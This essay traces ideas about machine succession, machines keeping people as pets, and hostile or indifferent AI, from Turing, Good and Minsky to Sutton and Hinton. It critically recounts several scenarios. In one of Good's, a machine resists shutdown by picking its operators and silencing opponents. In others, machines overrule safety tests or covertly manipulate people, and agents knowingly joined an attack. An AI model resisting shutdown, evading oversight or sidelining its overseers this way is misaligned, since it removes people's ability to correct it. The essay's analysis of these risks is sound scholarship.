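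The ratio of people to machines can fall without anyone dying. If a community starts with equal numbers of both, and the people double every thirty years while the machines double every two, then after thirty years people make up only about one in 16,000 of the community, though there are twice as many of them as before. The threat to people comes from competition between communities. If people slow their communities down, each community gains by having fewer of them. Moravec seems to have expected this to continue until no people were left, because he offered the consolation that machines could keep the information in our minds and genes and reconstitute a human community "if an appropriate circumstance ever arose", which would be unnecessary if one still existed.

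He thought this "may not be as bad as it sounds". Everyone dies anyway, he argued, and whatever immortality we can hope for lies in our children and our culture. We should therefore be happy to see that culture become as capable as possible. He also thought it would be dangerous to hold it back, because sooner or later a deadly virus, an asteroid or invaders from another star would arrive, and more capable offspring would deal with them better.

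The argument from death proves less than he wanted. A couple who know they will die may still care deeply whether their grandchildren live. The argument from disaster also leaves out who would survive. A virus that kills people would not infect a machine, so the culture might survive even if all the people in it died. More capable machines would protect people from the virus only if that was one of their aims.

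### Jastrow's silicon species

The idea spread beyond AI researchers to Robert Jastrow, who directed NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies and used computers in his work. In his 1978 essay *Toward an Intelligence Beyond Man's*, he predicted that in about fifteen years people would see the computer as "an emergent form of life". He answered the objection that computers have no drives by saying that programmers could put them in. He claimed that Samuel had given his checkers program the "will to win" by making it try harder when it was losing. Samuel would hardly have described it that way, since he had insisted in *Science* that machines have no will.

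Jastrow also reported the view of John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, that people and computers would form a lasting union in which people would supply electricity and spare parts and computers would look after society's needs. Jastrow wrote in *Time* that the partnership would not last very long. The human brain had not grown in 100,000 years, while computer power had increased tenfold every eight years since 1946. Judging by the past, he expected a new species to surpass people as people had surpassed *Homo erectus*, and he thought it would probably be made of silicon.

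He was vague about when this would happen. In the same essay, he predicted that silicon would begin to match the brain's reasoning power in the 1990s and that the new species would take about a million years to evolve. In a *Penthouse* interview that year, excerpted in Afflictor's *I Say That Computers, As We Call Them, Are A Newly Emerging*, he expected biological leadership to end in the thirtieth or fortieth century, and a successor that distant is easier to welcome. For people alive in 1978, he expected something milder, machines that would work alongside human managers and be narrow but powerful, like a new Ph.D.

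The interviewer asked whether the computers would triumph in the end. Jastrow said they would, in the sense that the mammals triumphed over the dinosaurs, and called it "the next stage of perfection". This comparison undermines the idea of machines as our descendants, because mammals did not descend from dinosaurs. They lived beside the dinosaurs for more than a hundred million years and took over much of the world after a catastrophe killed most of the dinosaurs.

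### What the argument needs

Moravec and Jastrow reasoned in slightly different ways, but the argument they shared runs roughly like this:

1. Evolution has produced greater and greater intelligence.
2. Machines can continue this much faster than human bodies can.
3. People make the machines, so the machines are their descendants.
4. When descendants surpass their ancestors, the ancestors have achieved something and should be glad.

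A paleontologist attacked the evolutionary part of Jastrow's argument in April 1982, when he reviewed Jastrow's later book *The Enchanted Loom* for The New York Review of Books. He found no steady trend towards intelligence. Most multicellular animals are insects, which thrive without becoming more intelligent, and for five-sixths of life's history there were only bacteria and blue-green algae, whose appearance changed little. He compared life to a bush with millions of branches, of which ours is one. Even a real trend in biology would be weak evidence about computers, he added, because computers do not breed. He agreed with Jastrow that machines might one day match human insight, but preferred to call this a break in the earth's history.

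The criticism weakens Jastrow's argument more than Moravec's. Moravec did cite evolution, noting that octopuses and birds had become intelligent independently of mammals, but he used this mainly to show that engineers could build intelligence too. His forecast depended on competition. If machines can multiply faster and need fewer resources, they may outnumber people whether or not evolution has a direction. But success in competition gives the losers no reason to be pleased. Rats that reach a remote island, for example, often thrive there and harm the seabirds.

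The argument for welcoming machines as successors depends on the premise that greater intelligence is better. In *Pamela McCorduck* (2019), an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, McCorduck recalled that when she first took an interest in AI, she had felt, like most people in the field, that "more intelligence was like more virtue". She said she still believed this in a way, though she had come to think that there were many kinds of intelligence and that machines needed them all. The premise is partly true, since a well-meaning doctor does more good by understanding the disease, and people have done many cruel things because they believed something false. But understanding also helps people who intend harm, such as a poisoner who knows medicine.

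The argument also depends on machines inheriting what people value, and the three men differed on this. Moravec thought the machine society "can, and for its own benefit probably should", take along everything we consider important. But what benefits that society depends on its aims, and it could store what we value without valuing it. Jastrow expected the silicon beings to have no human emotions and admitted he did not know what their "kicks" would be, though he hoped they might enjoy beauty and the search for order in the universe. Fredkin expected machines to have independent goals. If machines did not inherit what people value, people would be welcoming intelligence for its own sake, whatever it was used for.

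### Machines as children

Calling machines our offspring makes stepping aside for them seem natural. Most parents hope their children will do better than they did, and accept that the children will reject some of their opinions. They can accept this because parents and children agree on so much without discussing it. A daughter may leave her parents' church and vote against their party, but she still wants breathable air. Like her parents, she has a human brain and body, feels pain and loneliness, and spent many years depending on the people who brought her up.

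A machine shares with its makers only what they give it, on purpose or by accident. Samuel had to give his checkers program even a preference for keeping its pieces, whereas a baby prefers eating to starving without being told.

Moravec could reply that children need not share their parents' genes, since an adopted son may be unrelated to his parents and is no less theirs. This fits his claim that the machines would descend from our culture and not our genes. But an adopted son still gets his human nature from his biological parents. Adoption does show that a family's members need not be genetically related, but not that upbringing would have the same effect on something that did not start out human.

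AI companies now transmit far more to their machines than a Stanford programmer could have typed in, because they train models on enormous quantities of human writing, including a great deal of moral argument. The models evidently absorb some of it, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face recognized the attack as unethical but joined in anyway. Like many human children, a machine can therefore learn what people value without being governed by it.

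The comparison with children also fails on timing. Children take over from parents who are growing old, and later hand over to children of their own. Moravec's machines would take over from people of every age, and human children would no longer succeed their parents. A woman may be glad to leave the family business to her daughter and still object to a plan that leaves her daughter nothing to do.

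### Moving into the machine

Moravec had another suggestion, which he offered to "the egomaniacs among us". People fall behind because they evolve slowly, through genes and death, while machines improve by design. Redesigning people's genes would not help enough, he thought, because protein is a poor building material that is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures. So he described how an existing person might move into a computer:

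1. A surgeon, probably a machine, opens the skull of a conscious patient and examines a clump of about 100 nerve cells.
2. It writes a program that simulates the clump and runs it on a computer beside the patient.
3. It connects the computer to the brain, so that by pressing a button the patient can switch from the cells to the simulation and back.
4. Once the patient is satisfied that there is no difference, it makes the connection to the simulation permanent and removes the cells.
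5. It repeats this with neighboring clumps until the whole mind is running on the computer.

Moravec estimated that the human nervous system has about 100 billion nerve cells, or a billion clumps of 100. At one clump a second, the operation would take about 32 years. Afterwards, the patient could think a thousand times faster, travel to the moon by radio and keep spare copies in case of accidents. Moravec described the operation only to suggest what might be possible.

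The button is a weaker test than it seems, because if the simulation sends the rest of the brain the same signals as the cells did, the patient will report no difference even if there is one. In Moravec's defense, it is hard to imagine someone's experience gradually disappearing while all their thoughts about it stay the same. But he also said that the finished program could run on a second machine, giving "two thinking, feeling versions of you". A surgeon could presumably collect the same information without removing any cells. The program would then run on the computer, but the patient would still be mortal and outclassed by machines.

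Moravec's proposal that people join the machines through surgery weakens the comparison of machines to children. If the machines already carried on everything important about us, nobody would need surgery to join them. Moravec made the wish to join them sound like vanity, but he also asked how people could "retain our essential humanness" while changing into something more adaptable. He seems to have accepted that the machines' descent from human culture might not be enough to preserve that humanness.

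The surgery might not preserve people as they were for long either. Moravec expected the transferred people to exchange their own skills and memories for better ones, because the temptation would nearly always be overwhelming. Individuality would gradually wear away and leave a "community mind", which he hoped would also include dolphins, elephants and whales. People who had entered the computer to avoid being outclassed would replace themselves piece by piece, though they would have agreed to each exchange.

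### Sutton and his critics

Richard Sutton is probably the best-known researcher who defends succession today. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards. Samuel's checkers player was a forerunner of these programs. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession is inevitable because no government or organization can decide for humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He said the successors might be machines or people enhanced by machines.

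Sutton accepted that machines succeeding humanity could turn out well or badly, but he encouraged people to see it as a great transition in the history of the universe, from things that copy themselves to designed things. He said we could choose to see the machines as our offspring and be proud of them, or as alien and be horrified.

His case does not depend on Jastrow's ladder of evolution, and his point about divided authority is serious, because a country that gave up building such machines could not by itself stop others from building them. But even if succession is inevitable, that does not mean anyone should welcome it. Choosing to call the machines our children would not change how they treat us, though it would change how we treat them.

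An advocate of succession can also appeal to fairness. If machines could enjoy their lives, suffer and make discoveries, ignoring them because they are made of silicon would be a prejudice. This is a good reason to treat them well, but it doesn't require people to make way for them, just as fairness to a new neighbor doesn't require the other residents to move out.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute the assumption that such machines would inherit our values. They argue that companies grow AI systems through training rather than designing their goals, so a superhuman machine would probably end up with strange aims nobody had chosen and would kill everyone in pursuing them. Pride in such an offspring would be misplaced, because it would exceed our abilities but share hardly anything we cared about. Their forecast concerns machines far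 more capable than any researchers have been able to study, and it may be too pessimistic about what training can transmit. But if makers learn to pass on what people value, they should be able to pass on the wish that people go on living, which most people hold strongly, and a machine that inherited this wish would have little reason to replace them.

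## What did it mean to say that machines might keep us as pets or look after us?

Machines might want people to go on living but not let them decide anything important. People would live like pets, with an owner who feeds and protects them and runs the household. The best-known version of this idea from the period appeared in Brad Darrach's article *Shaky, the first electronic person*, published in *Life* magazine on 20 November 1970. Darrach, a journalist, quoted Minsky as saying that once computers got control, people might never get it back and would survive only as long as the machines allowed it. Minsky added that "if we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets."

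AI researchers seldom did more than mention the idea of machines as our keepers. Fiction writers developed it further because they had to show what such a machine wants and what a day in its care is like.

### How the remark came up

Darrach wrote about Shakey, a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute, whose name he spelled without the "e". Someone typed an instruction to push a block off a platform, and the robot, which could not climb, found a ramp, pushed it against the platform and rolled up. Darrach then turned to far more capable machines and to how much people already depended on computers. If someone disconnected them, he wrote, the telephone and power grids, the airlines, the mail and the distribution of food would face complete breakdown. AI experts expected economic planners to hand over nearly all control of the economy, and thought the Defense Department might have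 to do the same with military strategy. In time, diplomats would defer to computers that simulated the Soviet state. In this account, the machines acquire power without conquest, because each handover saves money or time.

Darrach asked what guarantee people had that the machines would consider human interests. Minsky answered that there was none unless people provided it, which would be hard, since people had never managed to guarantee that even their own decisions served their interests. Programmers could have a computer test each important decision for its value to human beings. But Darrach pointed out that a computer that wrote its own programs could presumably, without malice, write one that overruled the test.

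Minsky also explained why people could not just unplug the machine. He said that switching off a system that ran a country's economy or defenses would be like cutting off the country's food supply, and that the Russians were only about three years behind. Wiener had worried that people would not know when to use the off switch, whereas Minsky described a situation in which they might know when to use it but be unable to do so without serious harm.

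The remark about pets comes just after this, as the last line of a warning, and it has the form of a joke. Quoted alone, it can sound dismissive or even comforting, since most pets live well. According to Darrach, Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert believed that people had to solve the problem of control before they put computers in charge of anything essential to society's survival. Minsky also said he had warned the Pentagon "again and again" about getting into dangerous country. If people failed to solve the problem of control but were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets, and Minsky gave no reason to expect that luck.

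It is uncertain how far the words are Minsky's own. Earlier in the article, Darrach has him predict a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being in three to eight years. Minsky later denied making that forecast, but it is not clear whether he also disputed the remark about pets. Darrach did check the forecast with other researchers, many of whom thought it optimistic and suggested 15 years. The feat with the ramp was also real, since Cyberneticzoo's *1967 – "Shakey"* dates photographs of it to October 1969. But Darrach also called Alan Turing "Ronald". The remark sounds like Minsky, but it may not have been his considered opinion. A single magazine quotation would not meet the standard that a former associate of Minsky's set for John Horgan before a 1993 interview. In *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*, Horgan (2026) recalls the associate pleading with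 him to ask whether Minsky meant his "outrageous utterances", and to leave out anything he did not say three times.

### Fredkin, Quillian and Shannon

Others in the field besides Minsky said similar things. Fredkin's two machines, Sam and George, treat their human visitor more like a pigeon on the window sill than a pet. They show him less interest than an owner shows a dog, and they neither feed nor protect him.

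Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had signed the Dartmouth proposal with McCarthy and Minsky. He told the magazine *Omni* in 1987 that he could imagine a time when people would be to robots what dogs are to people, and that he was rooting for the machines. The comparison is almost the same as the one in *Life*, but Shannon seems to have looked forward to what Minsky had described as the lucky outcome of a disaster. People perhaps treat dogs better than any other animal, and it would have been equally possible to forecast that robots would treat people as people treat turkeys.

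Ross Quillian, an expert on computer memory, had taken a similar side in 1970. Darrach, shaken by what he had heard at MIT, went to him hoping to be cheered up. Quillian said he hoped people and machines could work together without conflict, but that if he had to choose, he would be loyal to "intelligent life, no matter in what medium it may arise".

Minsky may have come to this view himself, or may have held it all along. Darrach asked him whether evolution in circuitry had replaced evolution in protoplasm, and he smiled and said, "And why not?" In 1993 he told Horgan that people were "dressed up chimpanzees" who should devote themselves to creating beings smarter than they were. When Horgan objected that science done by machines would not be human science, Minsky called him a racist. Someone who thinks this way can believe that living as pets would be bad for people without believing it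 would be bad overall.

### Keepers in fiction and verse

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor named Sledge has built humanoid robots with orders to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They arrive in a small town offering free service, and soon they do all the work and forbid anything that might hurt someone. They give unhappy people drugs or brain surgery. Sledge tries and fails to destroy the machinery that controls the humanoids. They operate on him, and he wakes up cheerful, with no idea why he had ever objected to them. The main character, Sledge's landlord, has seen what happens to unhappy people, so at the end he assures a humanoid that he is very happy.

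The humanoids are misdirected machines. Sledge ordered them to obey people and to protect them, and these orders conflict whenever somebody wants to do something risky. Nearly everything carries some risk, and protection always wins, so the humanoids have few orders they can obey. They also judge for themselves whether they have succeeded. They treat a complaint about their care as a symptom, and their cure removes the complaint. McCarthy refused to count lobotomy as a cure because it destroyed the patient's personality. He would have had a good argument against the humanoids, but nobody in the town is in a position to make one.

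Isaac Asimov imagined gentler keepers in "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which four great Machines plan the world's economy. Small things have begun to go wrong, such as a canal falling behind schedule and some workers losing their jobs. Susan Calvin, a robot psychologist, works out that the errors are deliberate. Each harms someone who opposes the Machines just enough to remove his influence. Their makers built the Machines never to harm humanity or let it come to harm, and the Machines have concluded that humanity would come to harm without them, so they stay in charge as a means of looking after people.

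Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government, finds this horrible. Calvin replies that it may be wonderful. People never controlled their future, she argues, because economic forces and wars that nobody understood had always decided it, and now the Machines, which do understand those forces, manage them for people's good. But she cannot check that the Machines are acting for people's good, and relies entirely on the rule their makers built into them. The Machines do not explain themselves, because the truth might hurt people's pride, and from outside, a benevolent Machine that removes its opponents looks the same as one that simply protects its position.

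In *The Tale of the Big Computer*, the physicist Hannes Alfvén (1966) tried to show why people would need such a manager. He published the book under the name Olof Johannesson, four years before he won the Nobel Prize. Its narrator is a historian from the far future who admires computers so much that he thinks evolution existed to produce them. He argues that computers could not arise directly from minerals, so living things had to come first. He also thinks mammals outlasted dinosaurs because their nervous systems were closer to true computers. Alfvén was evidently joking, but Jastrow used the dinosaur example seriously twelve years later.

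The narrator's main argument is what he calls the Sociological Complexity Theorem, and its reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. People want a society that is stable enough to avoid war but still keeps improving.
2. To organize one, somebody has to study the society, decide what to do and then do it.
3. While they are at it, scientists and engineers keep changing the society, so the measures are out of date when they take effect and may make things worse.
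4. Many brains together could in principle work fast enough, but they have to communicate by speech and writing, which are slow, and the larger the organization the less it achieves.
5. No group of people can therefore organize a progressive society, although computers can.

The narrator compares this with forecasting the weather by hand, when working out a three-day forecast took more than three days. The joke about government is partly right, but a society can improve without anyone understanding all of it, just as a baker can decide how many loaves to bake without a model of the national economy. Computers also invent things, which speeds up the changes they have to analyze, and calculating twice as fast doesn't help if those changes also come twice as fast.

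Alfvén's narrator reveals more about why the computers tolerate people. He calls the time from the first computer to his own day the "symbiotic age". Computers relieved people of hard work and finally of "the burden of thought itself", while people built, improved and devotedly looked after the computers. Licklider had used the same word for his partnership a few years earlier, and the arrangement has the same weakness here. The narrator says that the age is nearly over and that the machines will then dominate completely. A chapter shortly before the one on the age's close is titled "Computer-controlled computer maintenance", and once computers can do their own repairs, people lose the job that protected them.

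Richard Brautigan's poem "All Watched Over by Machines of Loving Grace" (1967) doesn't say why machines would look after people. It describes a meadow where mammals and computers live together in harmony, and where people, freed from work, have gone back to nature and rejoined the other animals. He wrote it as a wish, though readers have disagreed about how seriously he meant it. Its last word, "grace", is well chosen either way, because in Christian theology grace is an unearned favor that nobody can demand, and Minsky described the same kind of favor as luck.

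### Why would a machine keep anyone?

People keep pets largely because of how humans evolved. They enjoy company, and small animals with large eyes tend to arouse the feelings that make people look after babies. Dogs have also changed to suit people, who for thousands of years fed and bred the ones they got on with. A machine would not have the feelings that lead people to keep pets unless its makers put them there or it picked them up in training, and people have never been bred to please machines.

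Other motives are possible but give less protection. A machine might find people useful, but in Alfvén's symbiotic age usefulness kept them safe only for a time. It might find them interesting, but scientists' interest in mice has not protected the mice. Or it might look after people because it could do so easily, since a superhuman machine with a vast economy could presumably feed everybody with a tiny share of its resources. A weak motive would then be enough, but the machine would still need one. Hardly any millionaires feed all the pigeons in the local square, though they could easily afford to.

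Owners who love their pets still control much of their lives. Most American dog owners have their dogs neutered, as often out of concern for the dog as for convenience. Breeders who loved pugs gave them faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. Owners decide where a pet lives, whom it meets and, if it is old and ill, when it dies. A machine that was fond of people could treat them in all these ways and still be a good owner by the standards of pet owners.

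Pets are also a small and fortunate minority of animals. There are far more farmed chickens than pet dogs, and most wild animals live or die without anyone giving them any thought. The United States had more than 20 million horses around 1915 and roughly 3 million by 1960. Many of the horses alive in 1960 had easier lives than their predecessors, with owners who rode them for pleasure, so someone looking only at those horses might conclude that tractors had been good for horses. Machines could likewise keep us as pets in a world with eight billion people or in one with ten thousand.

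### Is a well-kept life good enough?

If we were lucky and the keeper was kind, competent and content to have all of us, some people would think this a good outcome. Calvin's point is strong here, because very few people have ever had much control over the course of history, and many have been happy. A farmer in a well-governed kingdom could have a good marriage, good friends and good harvests without any say in how it was run. If a keeper ended war and hunger, most people alive would probably gain more than they lost. In *Life*, Minsky described a gentler version, in which automation does the routine work and the tedious thinking. He said this "could rehumanize" people by leaving billions of them free to do largely as they pleased.

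Simon was less sure in the same article. He said the work ethic might crumble too fast and masses of people might succumb to "the diseases of leisure". This is odd, because he had teased Heilbroner about much the same worry four years earlier, though here he said only that it might happen. Boredom is probably the smallest problem with being kept, since a clever keeper could provide plenty of interesting things to do.

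A more serious objection is that people want some things a keeper cannot give them. A good keeper, unlike Williamson's humanoids, would understand that a mountaineer wants to climb the mountain, not merely be at the top, and would let her climb. But people also want to decide together how to live, by arguing, voting and sometimes getting it wrong, and they want the result to count. If the keeper steps in whenever the result matters, they are not really deciding. Dogs lose nothing by having no vote because they never wanted one, so their happiness in our care is weak evidence about how people would fare in a machine's.

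Even someone who cares nothing for politics should worry about mistakes. A pet is like a tenant with a kind landlord and no lease, who may live comfortably for years until the landlord changes his mind, dies, or kindly decides that the tenant would be better off elsewhere. Nobody can correct a keeper that misunderstands what is good for people, as the humanoids did, or object if it later changes its aims. A kept life might therefore turn out very well and still be a bad thing to agree to in advance, because people do not yet know which keeper they will get. Calvin's defense does not answer this. Kings and economic forces also ruled people without asking them, but kings died and people overthrew some of them, and economic forces had no aim of staying in power.

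### Hinton's mothers

The stories suggest that people could rely less on luck by choosing the keeper's motive before building it. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, proposed this in August 2025 at an AI conference in Las Vegas. He thought that trying to keep superhuman machines submissive would fail, because they would be clever enough to get around any restraints. Instead, he said, developers should give them something like maternal instincts, so that they really cared about people. He said a mother and her baby were the only model we had of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. He admitted he did not know how to build such instincts technically.

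Hinton's proposal has one clear advantage over the test in *Life*. A computer might have reprogrammed itself to ignore the test, because the test restrained a machine that wanted something else. A mother who loves her child does not want to stop loving it. She would refuse a pill that let her sleep through its crying, because she can see that the child would suffer. Hinton expected most machines with maternal feelings to choose to keep them for the same reason.

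But the same reasoning applies to a motive that is slightly wrong. Williamson's humanoids would also have refused a change to their orders, on the grounds that people would then come to harm. If developers can build care that lasts, they need to get it right while people can still correct the machine. Evolution has shaped mothers over many millions of years, and some animals still eat their young. Developers would also have to judge the machine's care from its behaviour during that period, and a machine could learn from human writing what a caring mother would do without caring itself.

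Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who spoke at the same conference, thought Hinton had framed the matter wrongly. She wanted AI that preserved people's dignity and their power to act for themselves. Her objection restates the one about voting, and it is a fair criticism of the goal. It is less clear that it offers an alternative in the case Hinton had in mind, where machines are already much cleverer than people and restraint has failed.

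Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that Hinton was proposing a simplified version of an idea LeCun had recommended for years. LeCun wanted developers to build machines that could work only on objectives people gave them, within fixed limits. He named submission to humans and empathy as two of the most important limits. Such a machine would again be a servant, but with some of a keeper's feelings. The two limits will sometimes conflict, because a person may order something that an empathetic machine can see will hurt him. Sledge's humanoids had much the same two instructions, and the outcome depended on which one yielded to the other.

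The comparison with a mother also exaggerates how much the baby controls. A baby can get its mother out of bed at night, but it can't refuse a vaccination or choose the town it grows up in. It influences her because she cares about it, and she decides what caring requires. Human mothers hand over these decisions as the child grows up, and a good one works towards the day when the child no longer needs her, but people would not outgrow a superhuman machine. If the machine is to let them make their own decisions, including some it thinks foolish, its makers will have to give it that wish as well, because a mother's care for a baby doesn't include it.

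## Who pictured hostile or indifferent machines before 1980?

A few writers before 1980 considered machines with no interest in people, even as pets. In 1965 I. J. Good argued that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon, and that people's control over it would depend on its docility. By 1998 he suspected that the machine would make humanity extinct. Hardly anyone outside fiction described a machine that hated people. The other warnings were mostly about computers that would faithfully carry out the wrong instructions, machines with no reason to spare anybody, or takeovers for which the author gave no motive.

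### Turing's radio talk

In 1951, before artificial intelligence had a name, Alan Turing predicted a machine takeover in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He argued that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that people should "expect the machines to take control" at some stage, as Samuel Butler had described in his novel *Erewhon*.

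Turing gave good reasons why machines might become able to take control, but none why they would try. An engineer may be able to run a company better than its president and still not want the job. Perhaps Turing thought machines didn't need a motive, since people might put them in charge.

*Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes another remark from 1951, in which Turing supposed that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He thought people would still feel greatly humbled as a species. Simon later tried to answer this worry about pride, and Good tried to answer the assumption that people could control the machines by cutting the power.

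### Good before 1965

According to Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Turing and Good discussed intelligent machines while breaking German codes at Bletchley Park. Unlike Turing, Good wrote about the machines' aims. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), a research report for IBM, he expected machines that designed better machines to cause an "explosion", after which nobody would need to work. The result might be utopia or "the extermination of the human race", depending on how the machines handled it, so he thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving people. Good thought somebody had to make sure that machines served people, whereas Samuel, who worked for IBM, regarded this service as a fact about computers.

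Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Evolution took billions of years to produce the human baby, but only a million of those years involved creatures in human form. He therefore thought that getting from lizard to baby would be mostly a matter of expense, and that a small percentage more would pay for a baby Newton. If he was right, people would have little time to practice on machines of ordinary intelligence before they had to deal with more intelligent ones.

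Good wanted these machines "properly 'motivated'". Some critics said that a machine without pleasure or pain could not have motives, and he replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had a motive. The example is apt because a missile chases whatever its sensor picks out, including the wrong aircraft.

He also imagined a selfish machine that might refuse to design a better one to replace it. He treated this as an obstacle to progress and suggested letting the machine improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. That would satisfy the machine but also give a selfish machine more power.

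In the end Good wanted only one such machine, under the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia each built one, he supposed the two machines would hold a summit conference by satellite and presumably decide to join together. "Oracles of the world unite!" he wrote. He was at least half joking, but such a merger would mean that both governments had lost control of their machines, and Good considered it a possible route to world government.

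### The first ultraintelligent machine

Good's best-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), was based on talks he gave in October 1962, the month of the Cuban missile crisis, and January 1963. It begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He seems to have believed this because he thought people had more problems than they could solve. In a passage that Barrat quotes, he wrote that the machines would create social problems of their own, but might solve these along with those "created by microbes and men".

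An ultraintelligent machine would by definition far surpass people at every intellectual activity, including designing machines, so it could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, it should be able to improve on its own design.

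Good's "unquestionably" is still too strong, because the improvements might shrink. If each machine designs one twice as capable, the tenth successor will be about a thousand times as capable as the original. But if the first redesign adds half the original's ability, the next a quarter and the next an eighth, no successor will ever be twice as capable as the original. Good knew there might be a limit, since in 1962 he had called it only "odds on" that machine intelligence had none. Even with shrinking improvements, the machines would surpass people, because the original machine does so by definition.

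Good concluded that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat complains that people who quote the sentence usually drop this condition. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* puts a full stop after "make", so Good sounds unworried.

The condition is circular. People would ask the machine how to control it, but they could trust its answer only if it was already docile. A docile machine would give good advice and a hostile one bad advice, and people who knew nothing about controlling such machines couldn't tell the difference. People can sometimes check advice they could not have thought of themselves, as Ashby's head teacher could check a timetable. But the controls on an ultraintelligent machine would have to hold against something cleverer than the people who test them.

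Good named the condition but didn't explain how to meet it. *Speculations* devotes about four of its more than fifty pages to ultraintelligent machines and their value, and most of the rest to how a brain or machine might represent meaning and recall information. Immediately after stating the condition, he called it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction" (reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*). "This point" may mean the explosion or the need for docility, and in 1965 the remark was fair about both.

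### The machine that chose its operators

Five years later, Good described what a machine that was not docile might do. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas about the danger, quotes the passage from Good's 1970 paper on the social repercussions of computers. Some people had suggested being ready to switch off the machine. Good answered that the machine could recommend its own operators, suggest paying them well, and select older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. It could then replace them with robots. It could also have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

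The early steps are the most convincing, because the machine can only give advice at that stage and each piece of advice looks sensible. Any manager might hire experienced people for an important job and pay them well, so people might not notice that the machine was choosing who could switch it off.

Good did not explain in this passage why the machine would want to stay on. It might simply value its own existence, like the selfish machine of 1962. But a machine with almost any long task would have a reason to stay on, since it can't finish the task while it is off. Staying on would then be a subgoal of the kind that GPS could not form. On that reading the machine is indifferent, since it has people executed because they are in the way and would not need to dislike them.

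Good advised people to keep an eye on the machines' "motivation", as they should with politicians. But the comparison fails if their motives turn out to be bad, because voters can get rid of a politician, whereas Good had just explained how the machine could prevent people from getting rid of it.

In the same paper he considered a world in which people became redundant and finally extinct while a society of machines carried on. If the machines were not conscious, he thought, this "zombie world" would be pointless, with a utility of zero. He preferred it to societies in which a few people lived in luxury and most lived in misery, because he gave those societies a utility below zero. But they were not the only alternative to extinction.

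Good wanted someone to start an association to consider the implications of an ultraintelligent machine, and hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980. In 1982 he was still looking to the machine for help. Philosophers had failed to solve the problems of ethics in 2,500 years, so he would not rule out building the machine first and asking it to solve them. Anyone who tried this would have to trust the machine before knowing whether its ethics were any good.

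In 1998, when he was 82, Good wrote a short autobiography for an award and returned to the opening sentence of his 1965 paper. Writing in the third person, he said he now suspected that "survival" should be "extinction". He thought international competition made it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to end their countries' rivalry by merging. Nobody read the autobiography out at the award ceremony, and Barrat got a copy from Good's former assistant after Good had died.

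The autobiography also repeats a line from the first paragraph of the 1965 paper, that man would probably construct "the deus ex machina in his own image". A *deus ex machina* is the god whom ancient playwrights lowered onto the stage to rescue the characters. In 1965 the line ended a discussion of how such a machine would work, and Good expected the machine to contain something like a brain's circuits. In the autobiography the line appears next to the remark about lemmings, which makes the machine's resemblance to people less encouraging.

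*Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, also begins with Good's 1965 argument. Good's 1970 passage is closer to their concern, because it describes a machine that endangers people without any stated malice.

### Handing over decisions

Other writers worried about much less capable computers. The electrical engineer David Johnson and the psychologist Arthur Kobler, both at the University of Washington, wrote *The Man-Computer Relationship* (*Science*, 1962) to help people prove Wiener wrong about machines getting out of hand. They quoted the president of an accountants' association, who expected machines to soon make 80 to 90 percent of executive decisions in American industry.

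Johnson and Kobler thought the danger lay much more in how people decided when to use the computer than in its limited abilities. People turn to a computer when they feel uneasy about their own judgment and would like a neat answer. Its output has an "aura of respectability", and people who are short of time are tempted to accept it without question. A school principal, for example, might have to decide which children should repeat a year. A program that ranks them by test scores solves part of the problem, but a tired principal may treat the ranking as the decision. This is a case of misdirection, because the program was given a different problem from the one the principal had to solve.

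Johnson and Kobler advised people not to let computers act on human affairs without human judgment, at least until people could better specify what they wanted from the machines. This advice is sensible, but it depends on the same tired person in charge resisting the temptation Johnson and Kobler described.

Neisser argued in his 1963 article that if machines really thought as people do, there would be no more reason to fear them than to fear people. He saw more reason to fear the programs he knew, because they were shallowly motivated and social decisions have to satisfy many motives at once. A town council choosing a route for a road, for example, cares about cost, noise, the old oak and the widow whose house is in the way. A program whose only aim was to cut costs would be misdirected and indifferent to the council's other concerns, including the widow.

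Neisser's comparison was a little too favorable to people, who had started two world wars. A year later in *Fortune*, Burck reported the fear that neat, clean answers would tempt people to leave moral and social decisions to the computer. He thought this fear would no longer matter if computers ever surpassed people's brainpower, because their judgments would then be superior too. Neisser had not made that assumption. A machine could predict a tax's effects better than any minister and still aim at a result that nobody wants.

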